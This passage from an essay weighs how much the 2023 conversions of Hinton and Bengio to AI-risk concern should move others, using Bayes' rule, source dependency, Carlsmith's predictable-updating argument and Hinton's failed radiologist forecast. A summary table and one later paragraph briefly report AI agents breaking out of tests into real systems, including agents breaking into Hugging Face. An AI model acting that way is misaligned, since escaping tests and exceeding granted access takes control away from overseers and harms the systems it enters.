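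Bengio still calls himself "an optimist by nature". In January he put most of his hope in his research, but in November he talked more about people, who he said can change course quickly when they see danger, as they did in the pandemic. He thinks AI might even lead to a world without war, because the risk would be too great for nations to accept. He also said he should have seen the most serious dangers earlier.

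### The claims of 2023 in late 2026

| Claim | Who made it | When testable | State of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-level AI will arrive in 5 to 20 years | Both | 2028 to 2043 | Very fast progress in mathematics and software; the median expert still says 2050, on a demanding definition |
| Digital networks may learn better than brains | Hinton | Partly now | They know more and can share weights, but still need far more data |
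| Machines are closing the System 2 gap | Bengio | Now | Largely true where answers can be checked, but it took reinforcement learning as well as scale |
| AI will make it easier to do serious harm | Both | Partly now | No clear benefit to novices in the one laboratory trial; developers of 2026 models report greater risks, especially in hacking |
| Nobody knows how to make an AI agent controllable | Bengio | Now | Held up; agents have broken out of tests and into real systems |
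| A capable agent may try to take control from people | Hinton | When agents are more capable | Unauthorised attacks, but no known attempt at a takeover |
| AI will take many jobs | Hinton | Over the coming years | Fewer young people in exposed jobs, but no widespread displacement |
| People will not know what is true | Hinton | Now | AI is very persuasive, but fakes had little visible effect on the 2024 elections studied |
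| AI may cause human extinction | Both | Only if it happens | No direct evidence of how likely it is |

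## How much should these changes of mind persuade anyone else?

These changes of mind should persuade other people somewhat, and more about timing than about danger. Hinton and Bengio published their reasons, so outsiders can judge most of them directly. The two men's authority mainly adds a sense of how fast neural networks are improving, a subject on which they have more experience than almost anyone. They have no comparable experience of how companies, armies or hospitals respond to new technology, and Hinton made a famous mistake about hospitals in 2016. The researchers who changed their minds also drew on the same evidence and listened to one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than if they had reached their views independently.

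### What testimony adds to an argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, begins *Argument Screens Off Authority* (2007) with a man called Arthur, who hears a surprising claim about rocks. If a famous geologist asserts it without explanation, Arthur thinks it 90% likely to be true. If a 14-year-old delinquent asserts something equally surprising, Arthur thinks it 10% likely. This is sensible, because Arthur knows only who is speaking. But if the speaker explains his reasoning in detail and gives references, Arthur can judge the explanation, and the speaker's reputation matters much less.

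An expert's change of mind still matters a little. If he has thought about an argument for months, he has probably looked for objections his listeners have never heard of, so his accepting it is some evidence that he found no fatal one. He may also know things he can't easily put into words.

Anyone can examine Hinton's comparison between a trillion artificial connections and a hundred trillion in the brain. The argument has weak points, and his fame does not make it stronger. Bengio's impression that ChatGPT had largely mastered language deserved considerable weight in early 2023, because it came from decades of trying to build such systems and outsiders had no way to reproduce it. It deserves less weight in late 2026, because outsiders now have more than three years of further results to examine.

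### Why a convert's word might count for more

Someone who has warned about AI for 20 years would probably have issued another warning in 2023 whatever ChatGPT could do, so that warning is weak evidence about ChatGPT. Hinton and Bengio had not been campaigning about extinction, and they started after seeing new evidence.

They also spoke against their own life's work. American courts sometimes admit second-hand statements that went against the speaker's own interest, because people seldom say such things unless they believe them. Bengio wrote that accepting the danger meant questioning the value of his work and his own sense of value. This is good evidence that he was sincere, though sincere people are often wrong.

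It also helps that both men said what had changed their minds, because outsiders can check their reasons. Hinton named a specific belief about brains and computers, and Bengio named the abilities of two models and the ease of turning a model into an agent. But anyone who finds a reason weak can give that change of mind less weight.

Researchers who changed their minds also admit that they were wrong before. Bengio cut his estimate of the time until human-level AI from "decades to centuries" to 5 to 20 years, which shows that he is honest but not that he is good at forecasting. His earlier error shouldn't count heavily against him, because professional forecasters made the same mistake.

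### The radiologists

In a talk on 24 November 2016, Hinton compared radiologists to Wile E. Coyote, the cartoon coyote, when he has run off a cliff but hasn't yet looked down. "People should stop training radiologists now," he said, because it was "just completely obvious" that deep learning would do better than them in five years. Kawthalkar, who quotes the remark at length in *Should I have become a radiologist?*, was in his third year of radiology training at the time and recalls that few people in the field took AI seriously.

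The economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026) that the number of active radiologists in the United States had risen by about 10% in ten years and that there was still "a huge shortage". The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota has 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. The Star's *Your AI radiologist will not be with you soon* (2025) reports that one of them, Potretzke, saves 15 to 30 minutes on every kidney image with an AI tool she helped to build. The shortage would be worse if medical schools had taken Hinton's advice.

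Hinton told The New York Times in May 2025 that he had spoken too broadly when he predicted that AI would replace radiologists. According to AuntMinnie's *Hinton acknowledges mistake in predicting AI replacement of radiologists*, he said he had meant only the analysis of images, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He now expects radiologists and AI to work together. The New Republic reports that he has also predicted that AI will match radiologists in another 10 or 15 years. The magazine complains that people can always update such predictions, however often they fail.

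Hinton's explanation is believable, since he told Ford in 2018 that networks would be much better at interpreting medical images than at reasoning about them. But his advice to stop training radiologists makes sense only if analysing images is nearly the whole job. His knowledge of neural networks qualified him to predict how well they would read a scan, but not how many doctors a hospital would need.

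The economist Joshua Gans heard Hinton's argument in 2016 and found it compelling. *Prediction Machines*, a book about AI that he later co-wrote, looked at what else a radiologist's job involves and identified five roles that people would keep in the short and medium term. These included choosing which image to take, using live images during a procedure, and overruling the machine when the doctor has information it lacks. The economists' forecast was better than Hinton's, although they knew much less about neural networks.

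Hinton's warnings since 2023 also combine a forecast about neural networks with a forecast about society. He is well placed to say that AI will become very capable. Whether it causes a catastrophe depends partly on what companies, governments and criminals do with it, and on how well other people defend themselves.

The comparison is limited because hospitals have to decide to replace a radiologist, and Hinton later blamed some of the delay on the conservatism of the medical professions. Criminals can use AI without that kind of approval, and OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without anybody having to adopt them first. Always adding a few years to Hinton's forecasts wouldn't correct them either. His forecast for when machines would match radiologists was too early, but he now thinks his forecast for human-level AI was too late.

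### An illustration with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, can show how much a researcher's change of mind might matter. All the numbers in this example are invented.

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that the danger from AI is serious. Suppose also that a particular senior researcher will publicly convert with probability 0.3 if the danger is serious, and 0.15 if it isn't. Now imagine 1,000 equally likely worlds. The danger is serious in 100 of them, and the researcher converts in 30 of those. It isn't serious in the other 900, and he converts in 135 of those. Once the reader hears that he has converted, only these 165 worlds are left:

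30 ÷ (30 + 135) ≈ 18%

If a second researcher converts independently, with the same probabilities, 9 of the 30 worlds remain and about 20 of the 135:

9 ÷ (9 + 20.25) ≈ 31%

But if the second researcher simply follows the first, he converts in all 165 worlds, so his conversion rules out none of them and the probability stays at 18%.

Now suppose instead that, after the first conversion, a comparable expert looks at the same evidence and does not convert. He stays put in 70% of the serious worlds and 85% of the others:

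21 ÷ (21 + 114.75) ≈ 15.5%

A refusal counts for less than a conversion here because most researchers don't convert in either kind of world. It would take between three and four independent refusals to cancel one conversion. (The percentages are the reader's confidence that the danger is serious, not the probability of a catastrophe.)

The results depend heavily on the assumed numbers. Throughout the table, the reader starts out thinking there is a 10% chance that the danger is serious, and the researcher has a 30% chance of changing their mind if it is.

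| Chance of converting if the danger is not serious | After one conversion | After two independent conversions | After one conversion and one refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 12% | 14% | 11% |
| 0.15 | 18% | 31% | 15.5% |
| 0.03 | 53% | 92% | 45% |

So the reader has to ask how likely these men would have been to become afraid even if there were little to fear. The first row seems to me closest to right about the danger. ChatGPT would have astonished an expert whether or not its successors were going to be dangerous, and that astonishment may well have turned into fear. Their astonishment is more relevant to the question of timing, where a bigger gap between the two probabilities is easier to defend.

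The effect also depends on how likely the reader thought catastrophe was beforehand. With the original numbers, one conversion moves a reader from 1% to 2%, or from 50% to 67%. Two people can therefore respond correctly to the same news and still disagree almost as much as before.

### Are the converts independent?

In *The problem of dependency*, Pilditch, Hahn and Lagnado (2025) consider a patient whose two doctors give the same diagnosis. The doctors may have used the same test results, talked to each other, or had the same training. Each possibility would make their agreement weaker evidence than it seems, but in a different way.

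All three apply to the converts. They were reacting to the same few models. Bengio took his argument about digital hardware from Hinton's Cambridge talk, and Hofstadter mentioned Hinton's interview about regretting his life's work. Hinton and Bengio also spent decades in the same small movement. In the experiments that Pilditch and colleagues review, people are particularly bad at noticing when shared evidence makes opinions redundant. They may therefore count three famous scientists' amazement at GPT-4 as three independent observations, even though all three scientists are reacting to the same model.

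The dates suggest that these changes of mind were only partly dependent on one another. Bengio signed the pause letter a month before the news of Hinton's resignation, and Hofstadter had told Google's engineers in 2014 that AI terrified him, so Hinton's resignation can't have started either man's worries. On 3 May 2023, according to Fortune, Bengio said he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns. But he called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and said he was more optimistic himself. If that is right, Bengio's alarm is better evidence than Hinton's, because a pessimist is more likely to be alarmed whatever the facts are.

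Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a group of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller group of independent ones. In a simple case, n people estimate the same quantity, such as the number of years until human-level AI. Their errors are typically the same size, and the correlation between any two people's errors is ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Together they are worth:

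n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ) independent people

If the correlation between any two researchers' errors is 0.5, three researchers' opinions provide as much evidence as 1.5 independent ones, and even a hundred provide slightly less than two. Nobody knows the correlation between Hinton's errors and Bengio's, but if it is near 0.5, another change of mind within the same circle adds very little evidence.

Hinton's talk about radiologists is a good example of shared error. The Decoder notes that Richard Sutton, a leading reinforcement learning researcher, nods along in the video. Anyone counting expert opinions would have found two in agreement, but both men seem to have overlooked the rest of the radiologist's job.

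Pilditch and colleagues note that a source who has heard from another can sometimes be more informative than an independent one. Bengio was unusually well qualified to find a mistake in Hinton's argument about digital hardware, and he accepted it. His agreement is weaker evidence than if he had thought of the argument himself, but stronger than if he had merely repeated it. LeCun also knew the technology and was not persuaded, which has to count as well. Pilditch and colleagues also argue that standard Bayesian methods break down when the sources all talk to one another, as AI researchers do, so nobody should expect an exact figure for how much weight these changes of mind deserve.

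A reader's comment under the blog post *Somewhat against “just update all the way”* describes how these changes of mind could mislead the public. Suppose people announce, one after another, that they have come to believe something, and you can't assess their evidence. Each announcement should persuade you a little. But if they all found the same evidence at different times, you can easily end up more convinced than you would be if you had seen that evidence yourself.

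### Whose change of mind makes the news

Journalists are more likely to report on a famous scientist who says his invention might kill everyone than on one whose views have barely changed, so the public hears about a biased sample of researchers. Zack Korman, who stopped worrying about AI doom, received far less attention than Hinton.

With the invented probabilities from before, suppose there are 20 researchers eminent enough to make headlines if they convert, and that they decide independently. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

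if the danger is serious: 1 − 0.7^20 ≈ 99.9%

if it is not: 1 − 0.85^20 ≈ 96%

A reader who learns only that some eminent researcher has become afraid should barely raise their estimate of the danger, from 10% to about 10.4%. The reader needs to know how many researchers became afraid and how many could have. The main advantage of surveys like those of AI Impacts is that they provide this information. Their median estimate of the danger did not change in 2023.

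One small group largely avoids this problem. ACM chose Hinton, Bengio and LeCun for the Turing Award in 2019, years before anyone knew which of them would come to fear catastrophe, and the press reported the views of LeCun, who did not, as well as those of the other two. Two changes of mind out of three raise the reader's estimate from 10% to 27% if all three men are independent, and to 15.5% if Bengio followed Hinton. If one accepts the invented probabilities, the right figure is presumably somewhere in between, but three people are a very small sample.

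### Should the converts have worried sooner?

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith published *Predictable updating about AI risk* in May 2023, when many people had just become much more worried about AI after trying GPT-4. He thought their increased worry made sense if they had not expected AI to improve so quickly. But anyone who expects better models, and expects to be alarmed by them, should already be partly alarmed.

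His argument rests on a rule of probability. Your estimate today should equal the average of the estimates you might hold later, weighted by how likely you are to hold each one. Suppose you think there is an 80% chance that some future model, say GPT-6, will be "scary smart". If it is, you will put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 50%, and if it isn't, at 10%. Then your estimate today should be:

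0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10% = 42%

Someone who accepts those numbers but says 10% today is inconsistent. Carlsmith thinks people make this mistake because a machine that doesn't exist yet doesn't feel real. He compares them to young men who go to war knowing in the abstract that the trenches will be horrible. Under the same rule, you can't consistently think it more than 50% likely that your estimate will double, or more than 10% likely that it will rise tenfold.

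Carlsmith had made the mistake himself. In a 2021 report, he put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 at 5%, and the chance that people would build the relevant kind of advanced AI by then at 65%. Together these imply that if such machines did arrive, he would put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8% (5 ÷ 65). He realised he would be much more frightened than that, and soon more than doubled his 5% estimate.

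The converts are open to the same criticism. Hinton doubted in 2015 that people could control something more intelligent than themselves, and in 2019 Bengio accepted that nobody could be sure of solving the problem. Both thought human-level AI was possible. If asked in 2019, Bengio could probably have predicted some of the alarm he would feel if a computer could hold a conversation on almost any subject by 2023. On Carlsmith's argument, he should already have felt part of that alarm in 2019.

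Before 2020, Hinton and Bengio had already said publicly much of what they thought about the danger human-level AI would pose. The main news in 2023 was that they expected such AI much sooner. Outsiders who had already taken their earlier doubts seriously should therefore have revised their estimate of when it would arrive more than their view of the danger.

One defense of the converts is that GPT-4 was real evidence about when human-level AI would arrive, so they were right to wait for it. Suppose a researcher in 2019 thought human-level AI had a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years, and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it did. That made the overall risk 2%. After GPT-4, he raises the 10% to 90%, which raises the overall risk to 18%. The rule allows this ninefold increase if he had thought it at most one-ninth (about 11%) likely. He had given early arrival only a 10% chance, so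 he has been consistent. Carlsmith's argument is harder to answer as a criticism of what the researcher did in 2019, because a 2% chance of catastrophe is a lot to set aside while getting on with one's work.

Worry can also grow predictably without any mistake. Carlsmith, borrowing an example from the researcher Katja Grace, imagines people in a boat on a river with an 80% chance of a waterfall ahead. One waterfall in ten is deadly, so the risk is 8%. If there is no waterfall, they will pass an all-clear sign a mile downstream. They expect to see no sign, which would raise their estimate to 10%. But this can justify only a small increase. If their estimate jumps to 50%, they have either learned something else or had not taken the risk seriously before.

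A sceptic might reply that fear distorts people's judgement of a danger when they are close to it. Carlsmith raises this himself, with the example of somebody who is afraid of flying and knows that he will think a crash more likely once he is on the plane, but shouldn't raise his estimate in advance. Carlsmith generally trusts his future self more than his present self, because his future self will have seen more evidence. Yet people who spent the winter of 2022–23 talking to ChatGPT may have resembled the nervous passenger, since fluent language can make a machine seem more like a person than it is.

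Carlsmith says that if an old estimate was careless, it is best to "just say oops" and correct it rather than stick to it for the sake of consistency. A convert who broke the rule may therefore still have the right view now.

The rule also applies to the public. Carlsmith describes a sceptic who puts the risk below 1 in 1,000 because no leading journal has published the case for it. If a paper in *Nature* would raise his estimate above 1%, and he thinks there is a 10% chance that one will appear, his estimate should already be above 1 in 1,000. *Science* published Bengio and Hinton's paper on extreme AI risks a year later, though much of it was about policy. Similarly, a reader in late 2026 who plans to worry when more experts do should already worry in proportion to how likely that is.

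### Explanations by motive

People who doubt these changes of mind often explain them by the researchers' motives, but most such explanations can support either side. Hinton's age could mean that he had lost touch, or that he had nothing left to lose by being frank. Guilt might make a scientist exaggerate the harm his work could do, but by Bengio's own account, wanting to feel good about his work had helped him ignore the danger for years.

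Researchers who warn of catastrophe get attention, and there may be some vanity in believing they helped build something that could end the world. But Hinton and Bengio were already about as famous as computer scientists get, and some of their colleagues ridiculed the idea of an AI catastrophe. Carlsmith thinks that embarrassment, status and loyalty to one's group mostly discourage people from changing their minds. If so, other researchers may share these fears but not have said so.

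Company interests are just as ambiguous. LeCun and Aidan Gomez worked for companies that strict rules could hurt, but an AI company can also benefit if people think its products are powerful enough to be dangerous. Bengio had no such employer. Since 2025 he has run an institute whose funding depends on donors and governments taking the danger seriously, which can't explain why he changed his mind in 2023 but is a reason to check his recent claims as carefully as LeCun's.

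Suppose a convert wanted attention so badly that he would have spoken out with probability 0.3 whether or not the danger was serious. By Bayes' rule, his conversion would then leave the reader's estimate of the chance of serious danger at 10%. It would not lower the estimate, because a worthless warning is not evidence of safety. Similarly, proof that LeCun was calm only because Meta paid him would make his calm worthless as evidence, but it would not be evidence that AI is dangerous.
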